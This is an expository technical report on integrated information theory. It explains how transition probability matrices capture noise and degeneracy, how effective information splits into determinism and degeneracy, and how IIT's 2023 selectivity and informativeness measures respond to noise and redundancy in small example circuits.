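# Noise, determinism and degeneracy in the transition probabilities of hardware, and what they do to integrated information

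## How a table of transition probabilities records noise and lost history

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his co-workers have revised several times since 2004. It ties consciousness to physical organisation rather than behaviour. According to IIT, a set of interacting parts is conscious if it has causal power over itself as one whole, and has more of that power than any overlapping set. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) begin with features that they take to be true of every experience, such as that it exists for its subject, is specific and is unitary. They then work out what a physical system would need in order to have matching features. On their account, to exist physically is to be able to "take and make a difference", so a complete description of a system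 describes how its states lead to one another. The transition probability matrix (TPM) is a table that gives this description by listing, for every state to which someone can set the system, the probability of each possible next state. The analysis makes no further use of the laws of nature or the intrinsic properties of the material.

In the table for a logic circuit, as its designer draws it, each state leads to exactly one next state, but a neuron that receives the same input twice may fire the first time and stay silent the second. Many logic gates also give the same output for different inputs, so nobody can work back from that output to the input. Randomness and this merging of states both change IIT's measures, but whether randomness raises or lowers them depends on the version of the theory. Determinism raises integrated information in the 2023 formalism, whereas the revision in *Intrinsic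 Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, April 2026) gives a perfectly deterministic system none.

### Units, states and interventions

A unit is a part of the system that someone can observe and manipulate separately, such as a logic gate or a neuron. Most worked examples use binary units, whose states are 0 and 1. The state of a system lists the states of all its units, so two binary units A and B have four joint states: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with A's state written first. Time advances in discrete steps called updates. With *n* binary units, the transition probability matrix (TPM) has 2ⁿ rows, one for each present state, and 2ⁿ columns, one for each next state, so it has 16 entries for two units and 256 for four.

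To fill in the row for a state u, an experimenter puts the system into u, regardless of what it was doing before. This intervention is written do(u). She then records the state after one update, and many repetitions give the probabilities in that row.

In a swap pair, two units, A and B, copy each other, so at every update each takes the state the other had before it. The pair has the following table.

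| Present state (AB) | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Filling in this table requires intervening on the pair, because any single run shows at most two of the four rows. If the pair starts in 00 or 11, it stays there, and if it starts in 01 or 10, it alternates between those two states forever. The remaining rows describe what the pair would do if it were put in a state that the run never reaches.

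In the AND pair, both units compute the logical AND of A and B, so each is 1 after the update only if A and B were both 1 before it.

| Present state (AB) | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Several of IIT's measures compare a probability in the table with its average over all starting states, weighted equally. In the AND pair, the average probability of 00 is three quarters, because three of the four starting states lead there. Weights taken from observed behaviour would give a different average. For example, a pair that starts in 11 never leaves it, so its observed frequency of 00 is zero. Albantakis and colleagues defend equal weighting by arguing that a measure of what a system is for itself must be neither arbitrary nor relative to an observer, but the choice is open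 to dispute. *Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) mentions reservations about it, and counts it as an advantage of systems that cycle through all their states that their observed frequencies are equal anyway.

IIT also treats units as independent of one another given the previous state. The probability of a joint next state is then the product of the probabilities for the single units:

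p(ū | do(u)) = p(ū₁ | do(u)) × p(ū₂ | do(u)) × … × p(ūₙ | do(u))

where ū is the next state of the system and ūᵢ the next state of unit i. This excludes some tables that one could easily write down. Suppose that two units always landed together, on 00 or on 11 with even odds. Each unit by itself would have a probability of 1/2 for either state, and the product would put 1/4 in all four columns instead of 1/2 in two of them. A correlation that arises within a single update therefore has no place in the formalism. Units can influence each other only from one update to the next.

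Neither pair contains any randomness. The simplest system that does is a single unit that copies its own state imperfectly, which Mayner and colleagues use as their first example. This noisy copy unit keeps its state with reliability r and switches with error probability ε = 1 − r. Here is its table at three values of r.

| Present state | r = 1: next 0 | r = 1: next 1 | r = 0.9: next 0 | r = 0.9: next 1 | r = 0.5: next 0 | r = 0.5: next 1 |
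|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Rows and columns

Every row of a TPM adds up to 1 because the system must enter some next state. Noise spreads that total over more than one column. At r = 1, each row of the noisy copy unit has a single entry of 1, so the present state determines the next. At r = 0.9, each row is split between two columns, with most of the probability in one. At r = 0.5, the split is even, and setting the unit to 0 rather than 1 makes no difference to what happens next. The next section gives a formula for determinism, which is high when each row concentrates its probability in one column and zero when every row spreads it evenly over all columns.

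Columns need not add up to 1, and degeneracy shows up as unequal column totals. In the AND pair, the column for 00 has a total of 3, the column for 11 has a total of 1, and the other two columns are empty. Every row still has a single entry of 1, so the current state determines the next one, as in the swap pair. However, the current state does not always determine the previous one. If the pair is in 11, it must have been in 11 before, but if it is in 00, it could have been in 00, 01 or 10, and there is no way to tell which. Because three of the four states lead to 00 and the fourth leads to 11, no state leads to 01 or 10. The pair can therefore be in one of those two states only if something outside it put it there.

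The swap pair has neither noise nor degeneracy, because each row and each column of its table contains a single 1. The AND pair has degeneracy without noise. A copy unit with r = 0.9 has noise without degeneracy, because both of its columns still total 1. The AND pair has both if each unit reaches its prescribed state with reliability 0.9, independently of the other. The rows for 00, 01 and 10 are then all 0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01, and the row for 11 reverses these numbers. The table is noisy because every row spreads over four columns, and it is still degenerate because the column for 00 totals 2.44 out of 4.

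Papers define "degeneracy" differently, and the definitions give different results for a noisy copy unit. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, call a system degenerate whenever more than one previous state could have led to the present one, which means the present state's column has more than one non-zero entry. A copy unit with r = 0.9 is degenerate by this definition, because if it is now in 1, there is a one in ten chance that it was previously in 0. *Quantifying emergent complexity* instead defines degeneracy using the average of all the rows, and degeneracy is zero when that average is uniform. By this definition the copy unit has no degeneracy at any value of r, even at r = 0.5, where its previous state can't be recovered from its present one. That loss is due entirely to noise, since both columns have the same total. This report uses the averaged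 definition because it separates merging from noise, which makes it more useful for comparing kinds of hardware.

The same patterns appear in larger tables. Marshall and colleagues build a system of four binary units whose 16 × 16 table has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column. They first make one unit, D, noisy, so that from the system's current state it goes to the same state as before with probability 0.6 and to the opposite state with probability 0.4. This splits the row's single entry across two columns. Then, starting again from the original system, they give D the same input–output function as unit A. The system is still deterministic, but A and D now always agree after an update, so eight of the 16 columns are empty and each of the others has two non-zero entries. The current state could have come from either of two past states, with equal probability.

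Whether a circuit loses its history depends on its whole transition table, so degeneracy can't be judged from individual gates. Albantakis and Tononi point out that, among units with one binary output, only COPY and NOT let one recover the input from the output; every other function sends several inputs to the same output. Yet a system built from such functions can lose no information as a whole. Suppose A computes the exclusive OR of A and B (1 if exactly one of them is 1) while B copies itself. A's new state alone leaves two possible inputs, but B's state identifies the right one, and the joint states 00, 01, 10 and 11 lead to four different states, 00, 11, 10 and 01. Three binary units have 40,320 such reversible tables, the number of ways to give each of eight states a different successor, and Albantakis and Tononi examined them all.

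### Causes, effects and cuts

Rows and columns are also used in the first step of calculating system integrated information (φs), the quantity used in IIT to decide whether a set of units counts as one system. φs is always calculated for a system in a particular state. The effect state is the next state that the present state does most to bring about, and the cause state is the previous state that does most to account for the present one. Both are chosen by a measure that combines how far a state's probability rises above its average with how much of the total probability falls on that state, a factor called selectivity. For the swap pair in state 10, the only entry in the row for 10 is under 01, so the effect state is 01. The only entry in the column for 10 is in the row for 01, so the cause state is also 01. For the AND pair in state 00, the effect state is 00, but 00, 01 and 10 tie for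 the cause state, with a probability of one third each.

A cause state in this sense need not be the state that actually came before. When the copy unit with r = 0.9 is in 1, its cause state is 1, even if it was in 0 and has just made an error.

A partition divides the units into parts and cuts connections between them, in one direction or both. Cutting a connection replaces its signal with noise, so the receiving unit's probabilities are calculated as an equally weighted average over all states of the lost input. When the swap pair is in state 10, A is certain to become 0 because B is 0. If the connection from B to A is cut, A becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the probability of the effect state 01 falls from 1 to 1/2. Cutting the connection from A to B as well lowers it to 1/4.

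φs measures this kind of loss across the partition where the system holds together least. Albantakis and colleagues compute the loss for the cause state and for the effect state and keep the smaller value. They then have to compare partitions of different sizes. A cut through many connections tends to do more damage than a cut through one simply because it is bigger, so they divide each loss by the number of connections that the partition could affect, and choose the partition with the lowest ratio. The undivided loss across that partition is φs.

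φs is therefore zero if any partition leaves the probability of the effect state or of the cause state unchanged. That partition's ratio is zero, and no other partition can have a lower one, however much it would destroy. The rule treats parts that lose nothing when separated as never having been one thing. The 2026 revision keeps this rule and adds a further condition.

A table with a single 1 in every row and column does not guarantee integrated information. Two units that each copy themselves have such a table, as the swap pair does, but no signal passes between them, so no cut makes a difference and φs is zero. If B copies A instead, while A still copies itself, a cut in both directions makes a difference because B depends on A. Cutting only the connection from B to A makes none, because no signal travels along it, so φs is again zero. The partitions have a direction because, according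 to IIT, a unit that cannot affect the rest of a system is not part of it.

In the 2023 formalism, φs also depends on the current state. Each unit in the AND pair receives input from itself and its partner. When the pair is in 11, replacing B's signal with noise lowers the probability that A stays at 1 from 1 to 1/2, and φs is positive. When the pair is in 00, A's own 0 already determines its next state, so the same replacement changes nothing and φs is zero. The swap pair has positive φs in all four states. The 2026 formalism gives both pairs zero φs in every state because neither has any randomness. The noisy copy unit is a single unit with no parts to separate, and Mayner and colleagues count all its power over itself as integrated.

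Marshall and colleagues used the 2023 formalism to compare three systems of four noisy threshold units, all with the same noise setting and all in the off state. When the connections were symmetrical, with no weak place to cut, φs was 0.34, or 48.1% of the system's power over its own states before any cut. When three units were tightly connected and the fourth only loosely attached, φs was 0.06, or 10.0% of that power. For two tight pairs with weak links between them, it was 0.15, or 21.2%. These differences came from the wiring, so a low φs is not by itself evidence of noisy parts.

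## Determinism, degeneracy and effective information

Effective information (EI) combines noise and degeneracy in a single number. It is the average information, in bits, that a system's current state gives about its next state when the current state is set at random.

*Measuring information integration* (Tononi and Sporns, 2003) introduced EI to capture all the causal interactions that can occur between two parts of a network such as the brain. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) describes the procedure. An experimenter replaces the outputs of part A with random noise in which every pattern is equally likely, and measures how far the responses of part B depend on the pattern. EI from A to B is the mutual information between the noise and the responses, H(A) + H(B) − H(AB), where H is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. Since the noise replaces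 A's own activity, B cannot influence A, so any mutual information comes from A's effect on B. EI is low if A hardly affects B or if B responds the same way to every pattern. Tononi added the values for the two directions and searched for the division of the system where the sum was lowest relative to the capacity of the smaller part. He called the sum at that division Φ, and φs developed from it.

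In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) applied EI to a whole system over one update, so that the system is both the source and the target. This version uses no partition, and it is the one that people usually split into determinism and degeneracy. The term "effective information" is still ambiguous. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, for example, it means the information that a whole system has beyond a given partition.

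### Deriving the two terms

Suppose that a system has N states, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability that state i leads to state j. Averaging the rows gives a mean row with entries mⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ, so each mⱼ is a column total divided by N. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines EI as the average divergence of the rows from the mean row:

EI = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / mⱼ)

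Entries of zero contribute nothing. If all the rows are identical, each equals the mean row, so every logarithm is zero and EI is zero. The state someone puts the system in then makes no difference to the probabilities of its next state.

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, log₂ pᵢⱼ − log₂ mⱼ, so the sum splits into two parts:

(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ = −(average row entropy)

−(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ mⱼ = −Σⱼ mⱼ log₂ mⱼ = entropy of the mean row

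EI is therefore the entropy of the mean row minus the average entropy of the rows. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state when the starting state is random and unknown. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the starting state is known. Their difference is the mutual information between the starting state and the next one.

Entropy can be no higher than log₂ N, its value when all N outcomes are equally likely. Adding and subtracting this maximum gives the split that Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi introduced:

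EI = [log₂ N − average row entropy] − [log₂ N − entropy of the mean row]

determinism = log₂ N − average row entropy

degeneracy = log₂ N − entropy of the mean row

All these quantities grow with the number of states. Hoel compares a switch that turns a light on and off with a dial that has 256 settings for 256 levels of brightness. Both are perfectly reliable, and each setting has its own effect, but EI is 1 bit for the switch and 8 bits for the dial. Dividing by log₂ N removes the effect of size and puts every term between 0 and 1:

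normalised determinism = 1 − (average row entropy) / log₂ N

normalised degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the mean row) / log₂ N

specificity = 1 − normalised degeneracy

EI / log₂ N = normalised determinism − normalised degeneracy

The 2013 paper calls the last of these quantities effectiveness. A quantity's name does not always show which form is meant. *Emergence as the conversion of information* gives determinism in bits, and *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives it as a fraction.

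### The values for the three small systems

Every row of the swap pair has a single entry of 1 and therefore no entropy, so determinism is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each column sums to 1, so the mean row has 1/4 in every column and an entropy of 2 bits, and degeneracy is zero. EI is therefore 2 bits, the maximum for four states.

The AND pair also has 2 bits of determinism, but its mean row is 3/4, 0, 0, 1/4. The entropy of that row is ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4 = 0.81 bits, so degeneracy is 1.19 bits and EI is 0.81 bits. Although the pair has no randomness, it loses more than half of the information a four-state system could carry about its past.

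For the noisy copy unit, both rows have the binary entropy h(r) = r log₂(1/r) + (1 − r) log₂(1/(1 − r)). The mean row is (1/2, 1/2) for every r, so degeneracy is zero and EI = 1 − h(r).

| System | Determinism (bits) | Degeneracy (bits) | EI (bits) | Normalised determinism | Specificity | EI / log₂ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap pair | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND pair | 2 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
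| AND pair, each unit with r = 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Copy unit, r = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy unit, r = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Copy unit, r = 0.75 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Copy unit, r = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(Rounding explains why the terms for the noisy AND pair appear to be 0.01 out.)

EI falls much faster than reliability. A copy unit that makes one error in ten updates loses almost half of its single bit, and one that makes one error in a hundred still loses 0.08 bits. If r drops below 0.5, EI rises again and reaches 1 bit at r = 0, because a unit that always switches is a perfect NOT gate. EI depends on how predictable the next state is from the present one, regardless of whether the unit does what its designer intended.

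One of Hoel's examples has both noise and degeneracy. States 00 and 01 each lead to 00, 01 or 10 with a probability of one third, while 10 and 11 both lead to 11. Determinism is 1.21 bits and degeneracy is 0.21 bits. EI is exactly 1 bit because the next state shows only which of these two pairs the system started in.

### Noise inside the degeneracy term

Hoel and colleagues describe degeneracy as deterministic convergence, meaning convergence that is not due to noise. Their formula gives zero for a completely random system, as they intended, but it does not always separate deterministic convergence from noise.

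The noisy AND pair in the table shows one way they mix. Its units compute the same function as before, and three of the four starting states still have identical rows. Yet degeneracy falls from 1.19 to 0.47 bits because the errors scatter the outcomes and make the mean row more even. Determinism falls by 0.94 bits, but EI falls by only 0.22. So if a circuit's degeneracy drops as it becomes noisier, that doesn't mean it retains more of its history. EI is a safer guide here because random errors added after the gates have computed their outputs can never raise it.

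Noise can also create degeneracy without deterministic convergence. Suppose a unit becomes 1 with probability 0.9 at every update, whatever its previous state. Both rows of its transition matrix are (0.1, 0.9), and so is their mean, so determinism and degeneracy are both 0.53 bits and EI is zero. The unit's next state is fairly predictable, but setting the unit to 0 or 1 beforehand would not change the probabilities of that state. Determinism alone is therefore weak evidence of causal power, because bias in a random device also raises it.

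### Sufficiency and necessity

*Quantifying emergent complexity* relates determinism and degeneracy to two older ideas about causes, sufficiency and necessity. Determinism generalises sufficiency, and degeneracy generalises the absence of necessity. The sufficiency of a state c for a next state e is the probability that c leads to e. The necessity of c for e is 1 minus the probability that e follows when the system starts in another state. In the AND pair, 11 is fully sufficient and fully necessary for 11. The state 00 is fully sufficient for 00, but two of the three other states also lead there, so its necessity is 1/3.

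The match is loose, however, because sufficiency is defined for a single transition and determinism for a whole row. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) gives the example of a state that leads to each of four states with probability 1/4. Each transition has a sufficiency of 1/4, but the state's determinism is zero because the outcome is as random as possible among four states.

They also point out that degeneracy includes the cause itself, while necessity leaves it out. In the swap pair, only 01 leads to 10, so the probability of 10 after any other state is zero and the necessity of 01 is 1. The mean row still has an entry of 1/4 for 10, all of it from 01.

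High specificity doesn't mean that each effect has its own cause unless determinism is also high. A noisy copy unit with r = 0.5 has the maximum specificity of 1, even though its two states lead to 1 equally often and neither has a necessity above 1/2.

The terms "sufficient" and "necessary" have also changed meaning since the older papers. In 2013, Hoel and his co-authors used "sufficient" for how well a state identifies its past and "necessary" for how much it specifies its future. The recent papers use "sufficiency" for certainty about the effect given the cause, and "necessity" for certainty about the cause given the effect.

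### Two other meanings of "degeneracy"

Biologists call a system degenerate when different structures can do the same job, as when several codons in DNA specify the same amino acid. Hoel and colleagues connect their term with this one because both describe several ways to reach the same result. But the biological term concerns parts and their functions, while degeneracy in a TPM concerns states of the whole system. A biologist would call two different groups of neurons degenerate if each can trigger the same movement. States merge in the TPM only if the whole system ends up in the same state whichever group was active, and any trace of the difference in some other neuron prevents that.

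Jake Hanson and Sara Walker found a different problem in IIT 3.0, the previous version of the theory, where several candidate causes can tie. Researchers also call these ties degenerate. A tie arises in a particular state of a system, and noise alone can produce one. The copy unit with r = 0.5 has two equally good candidates for its previous state, yet its averaged degeneracy is zero. The AND pair has a degeneracy of 1.19 bits, but only one state can lead to 11, so there is no tie in that state.

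### Why EI cannot replace φs

EI is an average over starting states, so it can hide large differences between them. For the AND pair, setting the system to 11 gives 2 bits of information about what follows, while setting it to any of the other three states gives 0.42 bits, and the average is 0.81 bits. In the 2023 formalism, φs for this pair is positive in 11 and zero in 00, and a single number for the whole table cannot express that difference. IIT's current measures, which the next section explains, apply to one state at a time.

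EI in its 2013 form also does not depend on whether a system is integrated. Two units that each copy only themselves have an EI of 2 bits, the same as the swap pair, although their φs is zero. Tononi made a similar point in 2004, arguing that the size of a system's repertoire does not show whether the system is integrated. His example was a digital camera whose sensor chip has a million binary photodiodes. The chip can enter 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, but cutting it into individual photodiodes would not change its performance.

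The 2026 formalism widens the gap between EI and integrated information, because it gives zero φs when each row and each column of the TPM contains a single 1, which is when EI reaches its maximum. Under either version, a high EI does not establish that a system has integrated information.

### The case for and against equal weights

EI also depends on treating all starting states as equally likely. In the AND pair, if 11 has weight w and the other three states share the rest, the next state is 11 with probability w and 00 otherwise, so EI is h(w). Equal weights make w = 1/4 and EI 0.81 bits. With the same transition table, EI rises to 1 bit when w = 1/2 and falls to 0.08 bits when w = 1/100.

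In a June 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls EI partly arbitrary and objects in particular to the equal weights. He mainly criticizes the comparison of fine and coarse descriptions, because equal weights on one level generally imply unequal weights on the other. A later section discusses that argument. He also questions Hoel's suggestion that nature may sometimes act on a system with the required distribution, answering that unknown interventions could equally well produce many other distributions.

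Comolatti and Hoel argue that weighting states by how often they occur, the obvious alternative, defeats the purpose of a causal measure. A causal claim concerns what would have happened under other conditions, which a record of the system's behavior may not include. Under this weighting, a system that settles into one state and stays there would have no causal power. The AND pair, left to itself, always settles into 00 or 11, so its EI would be zero in any long run. The swap pair's EI would be zero if it started in 00 and 1 bit if it started in 01, though its wiring is the same in both runs.

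Hoel argues for equal weights by analogy with randomised trials. Researchers assign treatments at random so that the result depends on the treatment and not on whatever would normally have led someone to receive it. Setting a system to random states similarly breaks the link between its starting state and its history. This is a good reason to choose the weights independently of what the system usually does, but a weaker reason to make them equal, since randomly assigning two patients to a drug for every one on placebo also breaks the link between patients' histories and their treatment. *Quantifying emergent complexity* points out that IIT's own defence of equal weights works only for people who accept the theory's postulates.

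Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge a problem with equal weights. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the plant would have lived if the friend had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had. A measure that weights every conceivable alternative equally seems to make both of them causes of its death. Comolatti and Hoel reply that the problem disappears when the model already includes only relevant events, as in a circuit with a fixed set of gates. They also consider a compromise that gives equal weight to the current state and nearby states only, such as those that differ from it in one unit. For the AND pair, EI is then 0.92 bits around 11, where flipping one unit changes the outcome, and zero around 00, where it does not. The compromise does not specify how near a state must be to count.

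If every row of a TPM has a single entry of 1, the circuit is fully deterministic whatever the weights are. Likewise, two states that lead to the same next state do so however rarely anyone sets the system to either of them. But the amount of degeneracy depends on the weights. Unequal weights would give even the swap pair a positive value, because its mean row would no longer be uniform. A figure for a circuit's degeneracy therefore has a definite meaning only if the weights are given with it.

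## Selectivity and informativeness in the 2023 formalism

The 2023 formalism uses equal weights, as effective information does, but it calculates two values for the system's present state, one for its effect and one for its cause.

### The effect formula and the cause formula

Let s be the present state and s′ a possible next state. Then

effect value = p(s′ | s) × log₂[p(s′ | s) / p(s′)]

where p(s′ | s) is the entry of the TPM in row s and column s′, and p(s′) is the average of that column over all starting states. The factor in front of the logarithm is the selectivity, the share of the total probability that falls on s′. The logarithm is the informativeness, which is positive when setting the system to s makes s′ more likely than it is on average. Albantakis and colleagues express the product in ibits, since it is a number of bits weighted by a probability. The effect state is the next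 state with the highest product.

For the noisy copy unit, the average of each column is 1/2, so the effect value is r log₂(2r), which is 1 ibit at r = 1, 0.76 at r = 0.9, 0.44 at r = 0.75 and zero at r = 0.5. The unit's EI is lower between r = 0.5 and r = 1 (0.53 bits at r = 0.9) because it also includes the term for the less likely outcome, which is negative.

The effect state can differ from the most likely next state. Suppose a unit always stays at 1 once it reaches 1, and goes from 0 to 1 with probability 0.6. Its average probability of becoming 1 is 0.8, so being in 0 makes that outcome less likely than average. Its probability of staying at 0 is 0.4, twice the average probability of 0.2 for that outcome. The effect state of the unit in 0 is therefore 0, with a value of 0.4 × log₂ 2 = 0.4 ibits.

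The cause formula needs the probability that the system was previously in s′, given that it is now in s. A TPM gives only forward probabilities, so IIT reverses them with Bayes' rule, treating all previous states as equally likely in advance. In practice this means dividing each entry in the column for s by the column total:

q(s′ | s) = p(s | s′) / Σₓ p(s | x)

cause value = q(s′ | s) × log₂[p(s | s′) / p(s)]

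For the cause, the selectivity q is the backward probability of the previous state s′ given the current state s, while the informativeness uses forward probabilities to measure how much s′ raised the probability of s. Because p(s) is the total of the column for s divided by the number of states N, the ratio inside the logarithm always equals Nq. The cause value of a whole system is therefore q log₂(Nq), which depends on a single probability. The effect value doesn't simplify in this way, because the column of the effect state can have any total.

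### Why IIT uses one term instead of an average

The effect products for all next states add up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. EI is the average of this divergence over the rows of the TPM. Early versions of IIT also used the divergence, and IIT 3.0 replaced it with another general-purpose distance. The present measure, called the intrinsic difference, comes from *A measure for intrinsic information* (Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues, 2020) and keeps only the largest term of the sum.

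In the motivating thought experiment, someone sits in a sealed room, reads symbols off a screen and has to pass them on with a keyboard. If one reliable wire feeds the screen, it shows a dot or a dash, and the symbol is always right. With eight reliable wires, it shows one of 256 characters, which is also always right. If only one of the eight wires is reliable and the other seven carry random signals, the screen still shows one of 256 characters, but the right one appears only once in 128 transmissions on average.

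The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1 bit for the single wire, 8 bits for the eight reliable wires and 1 bit for the mostly random set. The intrinsic difference for the same three cases is 1, 8 and 1/128 ibits. An engineer who designs both ends of the channel would accept the Kullback–Leibler figures, since a suitable code could recover the one good bit from the mostly random set. The person in the room sees only a whole character and can't tell which part of it is signal. Barbosa and colleagues argue that neurons are in her position, because a neuron can't arrange an error-correcting code with the neurons that send it signals.

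Three conditions lead to the formula:

- Causality: the measure is zero only if the distribution is the same as it would be without any causal connection.
- Specificity: the measure belongs to one state, the one for which it is highest.
- Intrinsicality: the measures of two independent noiseless channels add up when someone joins them, but joining a completely random channel with m states divides the measure by m.

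Barbosa and colleagues prove that only p log(p/q), where q is the chance probability of the state, meets all three conditions when maximised over states and multiplied by some constant. The third condition is easy to check. If both channels are noiseless, p = 1 and the logarithms add. A random channel with m states divides both p and q by m, which leaves the logarithm unchanged and divides the p in front of it by m.

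The uniqueness matters to IIT because, as Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2021) argue in *Mechanism Integrated Information*, an experience has a definite quantity and quality, which can't vary with a researcher's choice of formula. But the proof depends on its conditions, and the division by m determines how far noise lowers the result. The paper concedes that this factor may look "somewhat arbitrary", but argues that if information belongs to one state, a random addition with m outcomes must leave that state with 1/m of its causal power. Someone who doubts that premise has no reason to accept the argument.

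The conditions have also changed. The 2020 version counts only increases in probability. The 2021 paper uses the absolute value of the logarithm, so a state can count as an effect even if the present state makes it less likely, which the paper calls counterintuitive. The 2023 formalism again counts only increases. Each version satisfies its own uniqueness theorem, so having such a theorem isn't enough reason to prefer one version over the others.

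### The AND pair in two states

In a system without noise, both values can be calculated by counting states. If k of the N states lead to the same next state as the present one, the effect value is log₂(N/k). If j states lead to the present state, the cause value is (1/j) log₂(N/j). When states merge, meaning that several lead to the same next state, informativeness falls on both the cause and effect sides, and selectivity also falls on the cause side.

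Only 11 leads to 11, so when the AND pair is in that state, k and j are both 1 and both values are log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. Three states lead to 00, so in 00 the effect value is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 ibits and the cause value is a third of that, 0.138. The same table therefore gives a cause value more than 14 times as high in 11 as in 00. In 01 and 10 the cause value is undefined, because no state leads to them and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero.

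The next table compares these values with those for the noisy AND pair, in which each unit has a reliability of 0.9. All figures are calculated from the formulas.

| State of the AND pair | Effect selectivity | Cause selectivity | Informativeness (bits) | Effect value (ibits) | Cause value (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, r = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 00, r = 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.138 |
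| 11, r = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.964 | 1.948 | 1.578 | 1.878 |
| 00, r = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.332 | 0.409 | 0.331 | 0.136 |

(Informativeness is the same for cause and effect here because 11 and 00 each lead to themselves.)

Noise reduces effect selectivity to 0.81 in both states but has much less influence on cause selectivity. The pair leaves 11 in 19% of updates, but it can enter 11 from another state only if both units err at once, which happens in 1% of updates. A noisy pair in 11 was therefore almost certainly in 11 before the update. In 00, merging has already reduced cause selectivity to a third, and noise barely lowers it further. Noise also makes 01 and 10 reachable, but their cause values are exactly zero because all four states lead to each of them with the same probability, 0.09.

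Redundancy makes hardware more dependable, but under these formulas it does not raise intrinsic information the way better components do. Suppose that three units each take the majority value of all three, again with a reliability of 0.9. Starting from 000, the trio has a 2.8% chance of a wrong majority after one update, while a single copy unit has a 10% chance of switching. But the trio in 000 has an effect value of 0.73 ibits and a cause value of 0.25, while the copy unit has 0.76 for both. Four of the trio's eight states lead mostly to 000, which is how it corrects errors, and this lowers its cause selectivity to about a quarter.

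Marshall and colleagues give these values for the four-unit system described earlier. In the original system, the cause and effect values are both 4 ibits. Giving unit D a reliability of 0.6 lowers both to 1.95. When D instead duplicates A, the effect value is 3 and the cause value is 1.5. The counting rule gives the same result because k and j are both 2, so the effect value is log₂(16/2) = 3 and the cause value is half of that.

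The noisy version loses more than half of its intrinsic information, although three of its four units are perfectly reliable. EI is an average and would fall only from 4 bits to 3.03, a small loss confined to the noisy unit. In the 2023 formalism, the uncertainty about D multiplies the value of the whole system by 0.6 and also lowers the informativeness. A noiseless three-unit system without merging has a value of 3 ibits, so leaving D out would lower the value less than including it does.

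### Expansion and dilution

Each unit added to a system increases the number of possible states, so picking out one of them is more informative. IIT calls this expansion. But if the new unit is noisy, the probability of the selected state falls, which IIT calls dilution. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) point out in *Upper bounds for integrated information* that a new unit can never raise selectivity, so it raises the product of selectivity and informativeness only if it adds enough informativeness.

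A system of n independent noisy copy units, all with reliability r, shows how the two effects compete. The selected next state is the one in which every unit copies correctly, and its probability is rⁿ. Its average over all starting states is 1/2ⁿ. The effect value is therefore

rⁿ × log₂(rⁿ / 2⁻ⁿ) = n × rⁿ × log₂(2r)

and the cause value is the same. Informativeness grows in proportion to n, while selectivity shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives 1 + n ln r = 0, so the peak is at n = −1/ln r.

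For r = 0.9 the peak is at 9.5 units, and the value is 2.96 ibits at both nine and ten units. For r = 0.99 the peak is at 99.5 units, and the value is about 36 ibits at both 99 and 100 units. These figures and those in the next table are calculated from the formula.

| Number of copy units | Intrinsic information, r = 0.9 (ibits) | EI, r = 0.9 (bits) | Intrinsic information, r = 0.99 (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
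| 1 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.96 | 5.31 | 8.91 |
| 20 | 2.06 | 10.62 | 16.12 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 26.55 | 29.81 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 53.10 | 36.07 |
| 200 | below 0.001 | 106.20 | 26.41 |

At the peak, rⁿ is always 1/e, so the system reaches its selected state about 37% of the time, however reliable its units are. When the error rate ε is small, intrinsic information peaks at roughly 1/ε units, with a value of roughly 0.37/ε ibits. For it to keep growing up to a million copy units, each unit could therefore make no more than about one error in a million updates.

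The same calculation shows when one more unit is worth having. Suppose that a system has selectivity p and informativeness L. An independent copy unit with reliability r changes its value from pL to pr[L + log₂(2r)]. This is an increase only if

L < r log₂(2r) / (1 − r)

The limit is 7.6 bits for r = 0.9 and 98 bits for r = 0.99. For a unit as noisy as D in the example above, it is 0.39 bits, far below the 3 bits that three reliable units already provide. A unit that adds to a small system can therefore take away from a large one.

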